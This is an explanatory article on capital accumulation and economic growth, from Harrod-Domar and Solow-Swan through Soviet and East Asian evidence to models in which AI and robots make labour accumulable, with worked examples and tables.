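# Capital accumulation under AI: growth by reinvesting output in factories and machine tools

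## How reinvested output becomes growth, and why workers cannot be scaled the same way

Capital accumulation happens when an economy uses part of its output to build up its production equipment. Capital here means produced goods that people use to make other goods, such as factories, machine tools, power plants, computers, and robots. It does not mean money or shares, which are claims on such goods. Economists have long thought that labor limits accumulation, because equipment needs workers and factories cannot make workers. AI systems and robots that do human work could ease that limit, but economists disagree about how much faster growth would be.

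### From a machine shop to an economy

Machine tools cut and shape metal parts, including parts for other machine tools. Suppose a shop owns 100 machine tools, each run by one machinist. In a year, after paying for steel and electricity, the shop produces goods worth as much as 40 new machine tools. It sells three quarters of that output to pay the machinists and the owners, and uses the remaining capacity to build 10 machine tools for itself. Five old ones wear out that year, so the shop ends with 105. If the new tools are as productive as the old ones and someone runs them, next year's output is worth 42 machine tools, the shop can keep 10.5 of that, and its stock grows by another 5%.

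The 10 new tools are capital goods, the name for newly made equipment and structures that will join the stock of capital. The saving rate is the share of output that the shop reinvests and does not consume, here a quarter. Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, here 5%. One rule ties these quantities together, for a whole economy as for the shop:

yearly change in capital = saving rate × output − depreciation × capital

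The change in capital is ΔK = sY − dK, where K is capital, Y is output, s is the saving rate and d is the depreciation rate.

Suppose a hypothetical economy has $300 trillion of capital and produces $100 trillion of output a year. Its capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed for one dollar of output a year, is 3. It saves 25% of output, so it builds $25 trillion of capital goods. Depreciation of 5% removes $15 trillion from the old stock. The economy ends the year with $310 trillion of capital, a gain of 3.3%.

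Dividing the rule by the amount of capital gives the growth rate, which is the saving rate divided by the capital-output ratio, minus the depreciation rate. Here that is 0.25 / 3 − 0.05, or 3.3% again. A quantity doubles in about 0.69 divided by its continuous growth rate, so this capital stock would double in about 21 years. Small changes in these numbers matter a good deal. If the economy saves 35%, capital grows by 6.7% a year and doubles in about 10 years, because the first 15 cents of every dollar of output only replace what wore out, and all saving above that adds to the stock. With saving back at 25%, a capital-output ratio of 2 gives 7.5% growth.

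This assumes that output grows as fast as capital. If output rises by 3.3% in the second year too, the net addition to capital is $10.3 trillion and the growth rate repeats. If nobody is free to run the new equipment and output stays at $100 trillion, the economy still builds $25 trillion of capital goods, but wear on the larger stock uses up $15.5 trillion of that. The net addition falls to $9.5 trillion, and to about $9 trillion the year after. This is an example of what economists call diminishing returns, in which each added machine raises output by less than the one before when other inputs stay fixed.

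### How a workforce grows

The machine shop now has 105 tools but only 100 machinists. It can hire five more from elsewhere, but an economy as a whole has only a few ways to add workers, and all of them are slow or limited.

A newborn takes about two decades to become a worker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people in the labour force from the age of 16, so the American workers of 2035 were all born by the end of 2019. The bureau projects 176.3 million of them, up from 170.8 million in 2025. That is growth of 0.3% a year, down from 0.8% a year in the previous decade. It expects the number aged 16 to 24 to fall by 2 million, and people aged 75 or older to account for 1.5 million of the total gain of 5.5 million.

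Migration adds workers to one country by taking them from another, so the world total stays the same. Working hours are limited by the length of the day. Schooling does raise the value of an hour of work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to measure this through shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce. Its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that these shifts added 0.5% a year to US labour input between 1987 and 2025.

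Richer economies have the most output to spend, but spending more does not remove the limit on their workforces, which grow the least. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, projects in *Employment and Social Trends 2026* (2026) that employment in 2026 will grow by 1.0% worldwide and 3.1% in low-income countries, but fall by 0.1% in high-income ones. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026), a UN summary of the ILO's work, links the gap to ageing populations in richer economies. These figures cover people in work, not everyone available for it, but the ILO also expects unemployment to hold at about 4.9%, so the world's workforce must be growing at nearly the same pace as employment.

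The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) relies on the same asymmetry. The bureau first projects the labour force, then uses that projection as an input to its model of the economy. If productivity rose faster by the same amount in every industry, the model would give higher output but the same employment. The bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and it does not expect its methods to give reasonable results if technology advances much more rapidly.

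Capital has grown much faster than labour. The table shows official figures for both, with doubling times calculated from each rate.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| US capital input, 1987–2025 | 3.4% | 21 years |
| US capital input, 2025 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| US hours worked, 1987–2025 | 0.9% | 77 years |
| US hours worked, 2025 | 0.4% | 174 years |
| US labour force, 2025–35 (projected) | 0.3% | 231 years |
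| World employment, 2026 (projected) | 1.0% | 70 years |

The capital and hours figures cover American private businesses outside farming. Over the 38 years, their capital input grew to about 3.6 times its starting level and their hours worked to 1.4 times. Output roughly tripled, so output per unit of capital fell, by 0.4% a year according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The decline is slight and has stopped for now, with a gain of 0.1% a year in 2019–25. But it came during decades of technical progress, which on its own would raise output per unit of capital.

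The bureau's measure of capital input also covers more than factories and machinery. It includes the services that firms get from equipment, buildings, software, and research and development, but leaves out financial assets. In 2024, software, research and artistic works contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth, while equipment contributed 0.5. So the headline rate probably overstates how fast the stock of American machinery is growing.

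### How easily machines replace workers

The owner could put the shop's five extra machine tools to use by buying models that need less tending and having one machinist run two. How far an economy can replace workers with machines in this way depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily capital replaces labour in production. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 2% more, it is 2.

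*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys what growth models imply if AI can do nearly all work. A longer early version (2020) illustrates the elasticity of substitution with everyday examples. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody with ten left shoes gains from an eleventh unless a right shoe comes with it. At the other extreme, buyers who see two goods as perfect substitutes take only the cheaper one. The elasticity between food and other goods is below one, so people spent a larger share of their incomes on food when it was much scarcer. The elasticity between handmade and factory-made goods is above one, so people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory-made goods when factories made them plentiful.

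Economists often assume that the elasticity stays the same however many machines and workers there are. Output then follows the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Here L is labour, ε is the elasticity, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and A and B are the productivity of each machine and each worker. When ε = 1, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a).

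An example shows why an elasticity of one is the dividing line. The number of workers is fixed at 100, the weight is one half, and A and B are both 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and 400 machines give an output of 1 / (0.5/400 + 0.5/100) = 160. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and 400 machines give an output of (0.5 × √400 + 0.5 × √100)² = 225.

| Machines, with 100 workers | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
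|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| 400 | 160 | 200 | 225 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the 100 workers limit output to 200 however many machines the economy builds, whereas with an elasticity of 2 output can grow without limit. After one doubling of the machines, the two economies' outputs differ by only about a tenth, a gap that is easy to miss in real data. Data from an economy that is only a short way down the table are therefore weak evidence about output in the bottom row.

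The bottom row matters because of how machines accumulate. In this example, machines and output are measured in the same units, each economy saves 25% of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. At 10,000 machines, the economy with an elasticity of 0.5 builds about 50 machines a year and loses 500, so it cannot sustain a stock near that size. Labour becomes the bottleneck whenever the elasticity is below one. The economy with an elasticity of 2 builds 756 machines, loses 500 and keeps growing. With an elasticity above one, capital alone can drive growth as long as saving more than covers depreciation, but that growth may be slow. Here each additional machine eventually adds only a quarter of a unit of output, so growth settles towards 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.05, or 1.25% a year.

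Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one in today's economies. They write that the scarcer input then limits output, so profitable inventions tend to be those that make each worker more productive, because "capital accumulates with output whereas labor does not". Rich countries have raised labour productivity this way by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

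### Work that an economy can manufacture

AI could make labour an accumulable input, meaning one whose quantity can be raised by spending output on it. A machinist takes years to train, and training one does nothing to train the next. Once a developer has trained an AI system, anyone with access to it can copy the software onto another chip in minutes, and each chip that runs it adds to the work done. Physical work also requires a body, and factories can make robots as they make cars. Chips and robots are capital goods, so if they can do what workers do, spending output on them increases the supply of labour. Artificial labour here means work done by AI systems and robots.

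Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe how AI adds feedback loops to the economy. Without AI, the only loop runs from output to saving, from saving to more capital and from capital back to output, and diminishing returns prevent runaway growth. Once AI can take over some of the tasks in each sector (they use 20% as an illustration), output can also buy computing power, which adds AI workers. Those workers produce more output and can also do research. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At its current rate of growth, the world's workforce would take about 70 years to double. The comparison is uneven, since AI chips started from a small base and a large economy full of human engineers and builders has supplied them, but it does show how quickly investment can multiply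 a stock of equipment when money is available.

Suppose that in the machine shop, a robot can run one machine tool and costs as much as the tool does. A tool and its robot together cost as much as two machine tools and still produce goods worth 0.4 of one each year, so the capital-output ratio doubles from 2.5 to 5. If the shop replaces all its machinists and goes on saving a quarter of its output, growth is 0.25 / 5 − 0.05, which is zero. The shop no longer needs to hire, but its savings only cover depreciation. Because it no longer pays machinists, though, it can save more, and if it saves half its output it grows by 5% a year without hiring. Cheaper or faster robots would also allow growth. Trammell and Korinek express this condition through A, which in a fully automated economy is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. A has to be high enough for reinvestment to exceed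 depreciation.

The shop still buys steel and electricity from industries that employ people. If machines also ran those industries and the plants that make the robots and chips, the economy would have self-reproducing capital, which is capital that can make more of itself, including the robots and computers that run it, without human workers. Its maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest steady rate at which it can expand by reinvesting all its output. For the shop, this rate would be 1 / 5 − 0.05, or 15% a year, which would double its capital about every five years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* computes such a rate for the United States from official tables of what each industry buys from the others.

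Researchers disagree about whether artificial labour would become a good enough substitute for human labour across the whole economy, and about what would follow if it did. In the Solow-Swan model, the standard account of growth through saving, reinvestment alone runs into diminishing returns, so lasting growth has to come from better technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that machines able to do all the work would remove that limit, and output could then double roughly every year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* goes further, describing growth that accelerates as machines improve, until the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks. The economists Jones and Tonetti expect the tasks that machines cannot do to hold growth back, even after machines do most of the others.

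## The view that reinvestment alone runs into diminishing returns

The standard view in growth economics is that reinvestment makes a country richer, but it cannot keep output per worker growing without better technology because of diminishing returns. Economists came to this view by correcting an earlier theory in which reinvestment had no such limit.

### Growth when machines and workers combine in fixed proportions

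Roy Harrod in Britain (1939) and Evsey Domar in the United States (1946) developed the earlier theory independently. In it, the growth rate equals the saving rate divided by the capital-output ratio, minus depreciation, which is the formula that gave 3.3% a year for the $100 trillion economy. If the capital-output ratio never changes, a country that saves more grows faster for as long as it keeps doing so. Domar wrote soon after the Great Depression, when unemployment was so high that firms could find workers for any machine they added. Development economists later applied the equation to poor countries, which also had many workers and little equipment.

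Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), showed what happens when the spare workers run out if machines and workers must be used in fixed proportions, so that whichever is scarcer limits output. Harrod had distinguished two growth rates. The warranted rate is how fast capital grows if all saving goes into equipment, and the natural rate is how fast the labour force grows. If people save 9% of output after replacing worn-out capital, and the capital-output ratio is 3, the warranted rate is 3% a year. If the labour force grows by 1% a year, capital grows faster than the workforce, and eventually two thirds of the machines stand idle. If the labour force grows by 4% a year, unemployment keeps rising. Households decide how much to save and population growth sets the supply of workers, so the two rates would match only by coincidence.

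### What changes when capital per worker can vary

Solow traced this awkward result to the fixed proportions. He kept Harrod and Domar's other assumptions but let firms give each worker more machinery when machinery is plentiful and less when it is scarce. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published a similar model in the same year. *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009) quotes Solow reminding a later audience that Swan's article contained the essentials.

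The Cobb-Douglas function makes the argument easy to follow. With the productivity terms set to 1, it is Y = K^α L^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and a 1% increase in capital raises output by α%. Dividing by the number of workers gives output per worker, y = k^α, where k is capital per worker. Reinvestment adds s × k^α to k each year. Depreciation removes a fraction d of it, and a workforce that grows at rate n spreads the rest over more people. So

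yearly change in k = s × k^α − (n + d) × k

The loss rises in proportion to k, while the addition rises more slowly than k because α is below 1. When workers have little equipment, the addition is larger and k increases. The loss then catches up, and k stops changing at the point where the two are equal, which economists call the steady state. Setting the change to zero gives

k* = [s / (n + d)]^(1/(1−α)) and y* = [s / (n + d)]^(α/(1−α))

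In the steady state, capital and output grow at the same rate as the workforce, n. The saving rate, s, affects the level of output per worker but not long-run growth. The capital-output ratio, which Harrod and Domar took as given, adjusts until the warranted growth rate equals the natural rate, and settles at s / (n + d), where d is the depreciation rate. With a fixed ratio, the two rates would match only by chance.

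In a competitive economy, α equals the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and economists often set it at about one third. The exponent α/(1−α) is then one half, so steady-state output per worker is proportional to the square root of the saving rate. Suppose an economy saves 18% of its output, its workforce grows by 1% a year and its capital depreciates by 5% a year. Its steady-state capital-output ratio is 0.18 / 0.06 = 3. If it doubles its saving rate to 36%, the ratio eventually doubles to 6, capital per worker rises to 2.8 times its old level, and output per worker rises by 41% (a factor of √2). The table shows the transition.

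| Years after saving doubles | Capital-output ratio | Output per worker (start = 100) | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 115 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 4.9 | 128 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 5.6 | 137 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5.9 | 141 | 1.0% |

Growth jumps from 1% to 3% a year, falls to 2% within ten years and eventually returns to 1%. The extra reinvestment also cuts consumption per worker at once from 82 to 64. Consumption takes about 26 years to return to 82 and ends at about 90.

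The size of the effect depends heavily on α. If α were one half, doubling the saving rate would double long-run output per worker. If it were two thirds, output per worker would quadruple, though the economy would take longer to reach that level. At α = 1 there is no steady state, and the Harrod-Domar equation holds again.

Solow showed that growth settles at the pace of the workforce in the Cobb-Douglas case, whatever the values of α and n, but he did not claim that every economy must settle down. In one of his examples, the elasticity of substitution is 2, and capital per worker rises without limit if people save enough. In another, population growth depends on income, so a small investment leads back to stagnation but a large burst can start lasting growth.

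In the Cobb-Douglas economy, output per worker can keep growing only if technology keeps improving. If technology raises the output from given amounts of capital and labour by 1% a year, output per worker grows in the long run by 1% / (1 − α), or 1.5% when α is one third. The extra half point comes from reinvestment, since higher output brings more saving and therefore more machines, but it too would disappear without technical progress.

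### How much past growth came from capital

In 1957 Solow estimated how much capital contributed to American growth between 1909 and 1949. He multiplied the growth of capital per hour worked by capital's share of income, subtracted the result from the growth of output per hour, and attributed the remainder to technical change. Output per hour doubled over the period, and capital accounted for about one eighth of the rise. Economists call the remainder the Solow residual, or total factor productivity. Since they find it by subtraction, it also includes better schooling, better management and errors in the data.

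An eighth is low by recent standards. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' rates for 1987–2025 imply that output per hour grew by about 2.1% a year and capital input per hour by about 2.5%. With a capital share of one third, capital accounts for 0.8 points of the 2.1, or roughly 40%. Part of the difference arises because the bureau counts software and research as capital. Neither figure measures how fast the country would have grown by reinvestment alone. In Solow's steady state with the same capital share, this method attributes a third of the growth in output per worker to capital, even though all of that growth depends on technical progress.

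The long-run record also fits the standard view. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities, drawn at first from American and British data. Capital per worker and output per worker rose steadily over long periods, while the capital-output ratio, the return on capital, and the shares of income going to capital and labour stayed roughly constant. If Americans had only accumulated more of the same machines, the capital-output ratio would have risen and the return on capital would have fallen.

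Hirofumi Uzawa proved a related theorem in the same year. If capital, output and consumption all grow at constant rates, technical progress must have the same effect as adding workers. When capital and output both double, an economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling every input doubles output) must have doubled its effective labour. If the number of workers has less than doubled, technical progress must have made up the difference. The theorem does not explain why technology developed this way, and the fit with the data is not perfect. American capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods since the Second World War, which suggests that machines have improved too. In Uzawa's two-input setting, such improvement is compatible with steady growth only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one, although versions with more inputs are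 less strict.

### Sending capital goods back to make more capital goods

These records come from economies where technology and capital rose together, so they provide little evidence about a country that sharply raises reinvestment alone. The Soviet Union did so from 1928. That year Grigory Fel'dman, an economist at Gosplan, the state planning agency, published a model of how this would work, in which growth depends on how planners use newly made equipment. Domar rediscovered the model in 1957 and brought it to the attention of both Western and Soviet economists, according to *Domar, the West and Russian economics*.

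In the version in *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), one sector makes capital goods for the whole economy and the other makes consumer goods. Planners cannot move installed equipment between the sectors, so they can only choose where new equipment goes. Each unit of capital in the capital-goods sector makes a constant amount of equipment a year, and there are always enough workers. The sector's growth rate is therefore that amount multiplied by the share of its output that planners send back to it.

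Suppose the capital-goods sector starts with 10 units of capital, and each unit makes half a unit of equipment a year, ignoring depreciation. If planners reinvest 7% of the new equipment in the sector, it grows by 3.5% a year, and if they reinvest 23%, it grows by 11.5%. Consumers do better at first under the 7% plan because more of the new equipment goes to consumer industry. After about four and a half years, consumer industry has received the same total under both plans. After ten years, it has received 72 units under the 23% plan and 56 under the 7% plan.

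Labour never runs short in Fel'dman's model, so growth never slows. According to the encyclopedia entry *Feldman, Grigory Alexandrovich*, he also left out the shortages of food, foreign exchange and skilled labour that faster growth would probably cause.

Soviet planners raised the share of capital goods reserved for making more capital goods from 7% in the 1920s to 23% by the mid-1930s. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) uses simulations to estimate how this affected the capital stock outside farming, which was 136 billion rubles in 1928 (in 1937 prices). In the baseline, planners keep the share at 7%, firms hire only workers whose output covers their wages, and the stock reaches 163 billion by 1939. Raising the share to 23% brings it to 259 billion, 59% higher. If state banks also cover firms' losses, so that factories can hire people who would otherwise be idle,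 it reaches 318 billion. Forcing peasants onto collective farms, which in reality led to famine, adds only another 8%, for a total of 344 billion. The actual figure was 345 billion. Matching one year's total is a modest test, but it supports the idea that capital goods can multiply quickly when planners reinvest them this way.

The actual increase was about 8.8% a year, which doubles the stock in a little over eight years. Allen also estimates that consumption per head rose by a quarter during the 1930s, although earlier scholars had found almost no rise. Both increases depended on factories being able to draw workers from a large rural population with too little work. Employment grew by 3.3% a year from 1928 to 1940.

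### The Soviet slowdown

The reserve of workers did not last. Allen's account of the following decades relies on growth rates that Gur Ofer, an economist who studied the Soviet Union, published in 1987.

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8% | 3.3% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| 1950–60 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
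| 1970–75 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| 1975–80 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% | −0.4% |
| 1980–85 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 6.3% | −0.5% |

Compounded from 1950 to 1985, these rates raise capital per worker about ninefold but output per worker only 2.7-fold. Over the same period, Soviet planners invested a rising share of output. This looks like Solow's prediction, but economists explain it in two ways. Either each new machine added less output because too few workers were free to run it, or the economy was using all its inputs less efficiently. The productivity column supports the second explanation only because Ofer's method assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one. With a lower elasticity, the return on additional machines falls faster as they accumulate, so productivity explains less of the slowdown.

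Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and workers' skills. They then fitted a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution to Soviet data for 1950–87. They estimated an elasticity of 0.37 and productivity growth of about 1.1% a year in every decade. On these estimates, Soviet technology improved steadily, and growth slowed because of diminishing returns to capital. They noted that Japan and South Korea had relied just as much on rising capital-output ratios, and argued that the Soviet economy fared worse because replacing workers with machines was harder there.

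Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in that calculation. Easterly and Fischer had allowed productivity growth to differ between decades, but their equation also made the level of productivity jump at the start of each new decade. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that Beare's correction raises the elasticity to 0.75 and makes the estimate much less certain. With the correction, productivity growth falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to 1.35% in the 1960s and 0.6% in the 1970s, and turns slightly negative in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), but a modified version of their model still gave a low elasticity. Productivity growth also declines strongly in that version, so they kept their conclusion that machines substitute poorly for workers but no longer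 found steady technical progress.

Returns to capital fall much faster at an elasticity of substitution of 0.37 than at 0.75. Suppose that in 1950 a 1% increase in Soviet capital raised output by 0.5%. After a ninefold rise in capital per worker, the same increase would add about 0.02% at an elasticity of 0.37, and about 0.32% at 0.75. It is unclear which value is closer to the truth, because the estimate depends on the data used. Saul got 0.37 to 0.40 from US Central Intelligence Agency figures, but 0.69 after replacing the agency's output and labour series with those of the Conference Board, a business research group.

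The capital series may be unreliable too. Vonyó and Klein (2017), in *Why did socialist economies fail?*, rebuilt the investment records of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland and found that official statistics increasingly overstated capital growth. If Soviet statistics had the same bias, the table overstates how much equipment the country added, and the evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than it appears.

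Allen rejects both explanations. He argues that Soviet planners made disastrous investment decisions once surplus labour ran out, and that the military took research staff and money from the rest of industry. He also doubts that poor incentives to innovate caused the slowdown, since those incentives were long-standing and growth fell abruptly around 1970. He agrees with Easterly and Fischer that the build-up worked best while there were idle workers to hire. But a planned economy may have been unusually bad at finding machines that save labour, so the Soviet figures are a poor guide to how far reinvestment could take a market economy.

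### The same question in East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also grew by investing heavily and bringing more people into work, but as market economies that traded widely. In 1995 the economist Alwyn Young applied Solow's accounting method to them for roughly 1966 to 1990, when their output grew 7% to 10% a year. He adjusted for workers' schooling and for the movement of people out of farming. He found that productivity grew by only 0.2% a year in Singapore and by around 2% in the other three, a good but not exceptional rate. Singapore's employed share of the population had risen from 27% to 51%, an increase it could not repeat.

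Chang-Tai Hsieh made the main challenge to these figures in 2002, measuring productivity from wages and returns to capital instead of from quantities. If Singapore had accumulated capital with almost no technical progress, returns on capital should have fallen steeply, but market returns had not. His estimate of Singapore's productivity growth was about two percentage points a year higher than Young's, which suggests that the national accounts overstated its investment. For Hong Kong and South Korea, the two methods gave similar answers. Accumulation therefore seems to explain much of the growth in those two, while Singapore, the most striking case, is the least certain.

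### What the view takes for granted

The standard view rests on two assumptions about labour. One is that machines replace workers only imperfectly. More than 3,000 published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour average about 0.9, or 0.5 after correction for publication bias. Both averages are below one, so labour would eventually become the bottleneck. But these estimates come from machines that needed people to run, repair and supervise them, so they are not evidence of how the economy would respond to machines that did those jobs as well.

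The other assumption is that an economy cannot use its output to make workers. Solow stated it in a footnote to his 1956 paper. Three years earlier, he and Paul Samuelson had proved that balanced growth is possible when every commodity helps to produce every other. Some economies in his new model had no balanced path, he explained, because "capital cannot be used to produce labor". If it could, α would in effect rise to 1, and a fixed supply of workers would no longer limit reinvestment.

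## The view that machines able to do all the work remove the limit

If machines can do everything that workers do, an economy can get more labour by building more machines, and Solow's reason for expecting growth to stall no longer applies. The simplest model of this case treats machines and people as perfect substitutes. Trammell and Korinek start from it in their survey, which they revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026:

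Y = AK + BL

As before, K stands for machines, L for workers, and A for the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. B is what each worker produces in a year. The thousandth machine adds as much output as the first, because machines do not need workers. Economists call a model in which output is proportional to capital an AK model.

### Growth with frozen technology

Suppose that A and B never change. The economy saves a share s of its output and loses a share d of its machines to wear each year, so

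growth of capital = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term, the investment that comes out of the workers' output, shrinks as machines multiply, and growth settles at sA − d. This is the Harrod-Domar equation again, except that growth no longer depends on a pool of spare workers.

The table uses an A of 0.33 and depreciation of 5% a year. At that A, a machine takes about three years to produce its own value.

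| Saving rate | Long-run growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | never |
| 20% | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 30% | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 50% | 11.5% | 6 years |
| 70% | 18.1% | 4 years |
| 100% | 28.0% | 2.5 years |

Full automation removes the ceiling on output, and the saving rate then determines whether growth is ordinary or extremely fast. An economy that saves less than about 15% of its output cannot replace what wears out, so its capital levels off. At 20%, it grows without any technical progress, but more slowly than output per worker has grown in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth unless saving is negligible or machines replicate slowly. On these numbers, a machine that builds a third of a machine a year replicates slowly.

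Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, used the AK model to explain why some countries grow faster than others for decades. A tax that discourages investment slows growth permanently in an AK economy, but only for a while in Solow's model. Economists usually dismissed the AK model because it left out workers. Rebelo answered by treating skills as a kind of capital, so that a fixed population could keep adding to its labour through education. Skills don't fit the model well, though. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, point out that a person can own any number of machines but can use only the skills she has learned herself. Artificial labour would fit the model better, since anyone with the money could buy more of it.

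### When a robot is worth building

Machines able to do every job could exist and still cost too much to use. Trammell and Korinek work out when firms would build them. In their model, firms can hold capital as ordinary equipment or as robots:

Y = T × (zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

T is general technology, z is the share of capital that firms hold as equipment, and each dollar of robots does the work of θ workers. A robot worker, meaning enough robots to replace one person, therefore costs 1/θ dollars.

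Start with no robots, so that z is 1. If a firm moves a dollar from equipment to robots, it loses what the last dollar of equipment produced, αY/K. It gains θ workers' worth of labour, and an additional worker produces (1 − α)Y/L. The switch pays when θ(1 − α)Y/L is larger than αY/K, which rearranges to

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

When α is one third, the last fraction is one half, so firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot worker. Suppose each worker has $300,000 of capital and produces $100,000 a year. A firm that spends $600,000 on more ordinary equipment then gains about $67,000 a year, which is also a worker's annual wage in this economy. A robot worker is therefore the better purchase if it costs less than $600,000.

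Past the threshold, firms put a third of every new dollar into equipment and two thirds into robots, and returns stop falling. Output takes the form AK + BL, and A depends on the price of robots. At $600,000 per robot worker, A is 0.11, and the economy would have to save more than 45% of its output for growth to last. A reaches 0.33 when a robot worker costs about $117,000. Workers help produce the output in a capital-output ratio of 3, so that ratio alone doesn't imply an A of 0.33. An economy without workers has to pay for machines to do their share, so the growth rates in the table already assume fairly cheap robots.

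Firms can start using robots even if robots never get cheaper. As general technology improves, wages and capital per worker rise together while the price of a robot worker stays the same. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, a robot worker that costs four times today's threshold price will become worth building in about 70 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fast growth will probably arrive at some point even if progress in robotics stops. This requires general technology to keep improving. If it stopped improving too, an economy like the one above, with a constant workforce and a saving rate of 20%, would level off at about $460,000 of capital per worker, and nobody would build robot workers that cost more than about $920,000.

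Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, are less sure that a market economy ends up fully automated. In their model, firms automate all tasks in the long run only if renting capital is cheap enough compared with wages. Otherwise people keep finding new tasks they do better than machines, and growth stays balanced. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of abilities, so a machine that matched all of them could do the new tasks too. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines can match every human ability at a price firms would pay.

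### Automating only the industries that make equipment

Capital can grow without limit even if people still make most of what consumers buy. In the two-sector version of the model, machines alone make capital goods, while consumer goods need both machines and workers. If the capital-goods sector uses a share s of capital, capital grows at sA − d as before. Consumer output follows a Cobb-Douglas function with a fixed number of workers, so it grows at α times that rate.

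With an α of one third and the earlier values of A and d, if an economy uses 70% of its machines to build other machines, its capital grows 18% a year and its consumption 6%. If it uses 20%, consumption grows about 0.5% a year. Fel'dman's planners faced the same choice, but they relied on a reserve of peasants for labor instead of robots.

The number of machines would then be a misleading guide to living standards. In Rebelo's version, capital goods become steadily cheaper relative to consumer goods, by about 12% a year in the faster example, and total income measured in consumer goods rises only as fast as consumption. Workers keep two thirds of the income from making consumer goods.

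This result requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in consumer industries to be exactly one. If it is below one, consumption hits a ceiling however many machines the economy builds. If it is above one, machines eventually produce most consumer goods too, and the workers' share falls. Trammell and Korinek regard an elasticity of exactly one as unlikely and set that case aside. They also report that unfinished work by one of them on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment shows little sign so far of a growth explosion starting there.

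### Hanson's estimate

The economist Robin Hanson modelled full automation in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02, and all other capital, including education, 0.5. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. At first people do the work and computers assist them. Once computers are cheap enough to run software that can do people's jobs, labour's weight is added to theirs, which rises to 0.27.

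| Contribution to growth | People do the work | Computers do the work |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Population | 0.38% | 0 |
| Falling computer prices | 0.69% | 9.36% |
| Total before reinvestment | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Multiplier from reinvestment | 2.08 | 4.35 |
| Growth of output a year | 4.3% | 45% |

The world economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. Hanson also considers a case in which people keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. If labour keeps a weight of 0.05 in that case, the economy doubles every 27 months.

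Most of the 45% comes from cheaper computers. If their price halved every four years, growth would be about 25%, and if it stopped falling, growth would be 4.3%, the same as before automation. Hanson therefore does not show that reinvestment is enough when technology is frozen. His three weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, and growth in his model would eventually stop without technical progress. He chose weights this low to keep his estimate conservative.

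He also leaves out depreciation and lets investors build and use new capital instantly. Hanson suggests logarithmic preferences for his investors. If they also discount the future by 3% a year, his equations imply that they reinvest nearly three quarters of output during the fast phase, which is close to the 70% row of the earlier table.

In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, and that only the slow growth of the workforce stops the whole economy from doing the same. With substitutes for almost all workers, he thinks output could double every month or so. In the AK model, that would require each machine to build more than eight machines a year even if nobody consumed anything, about 25 times the rate in the table. Whether industry could come close to that depends on how much equipment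 it takes to make equipment, including the mines and power plants that supply each factory.

### The labour share and wages

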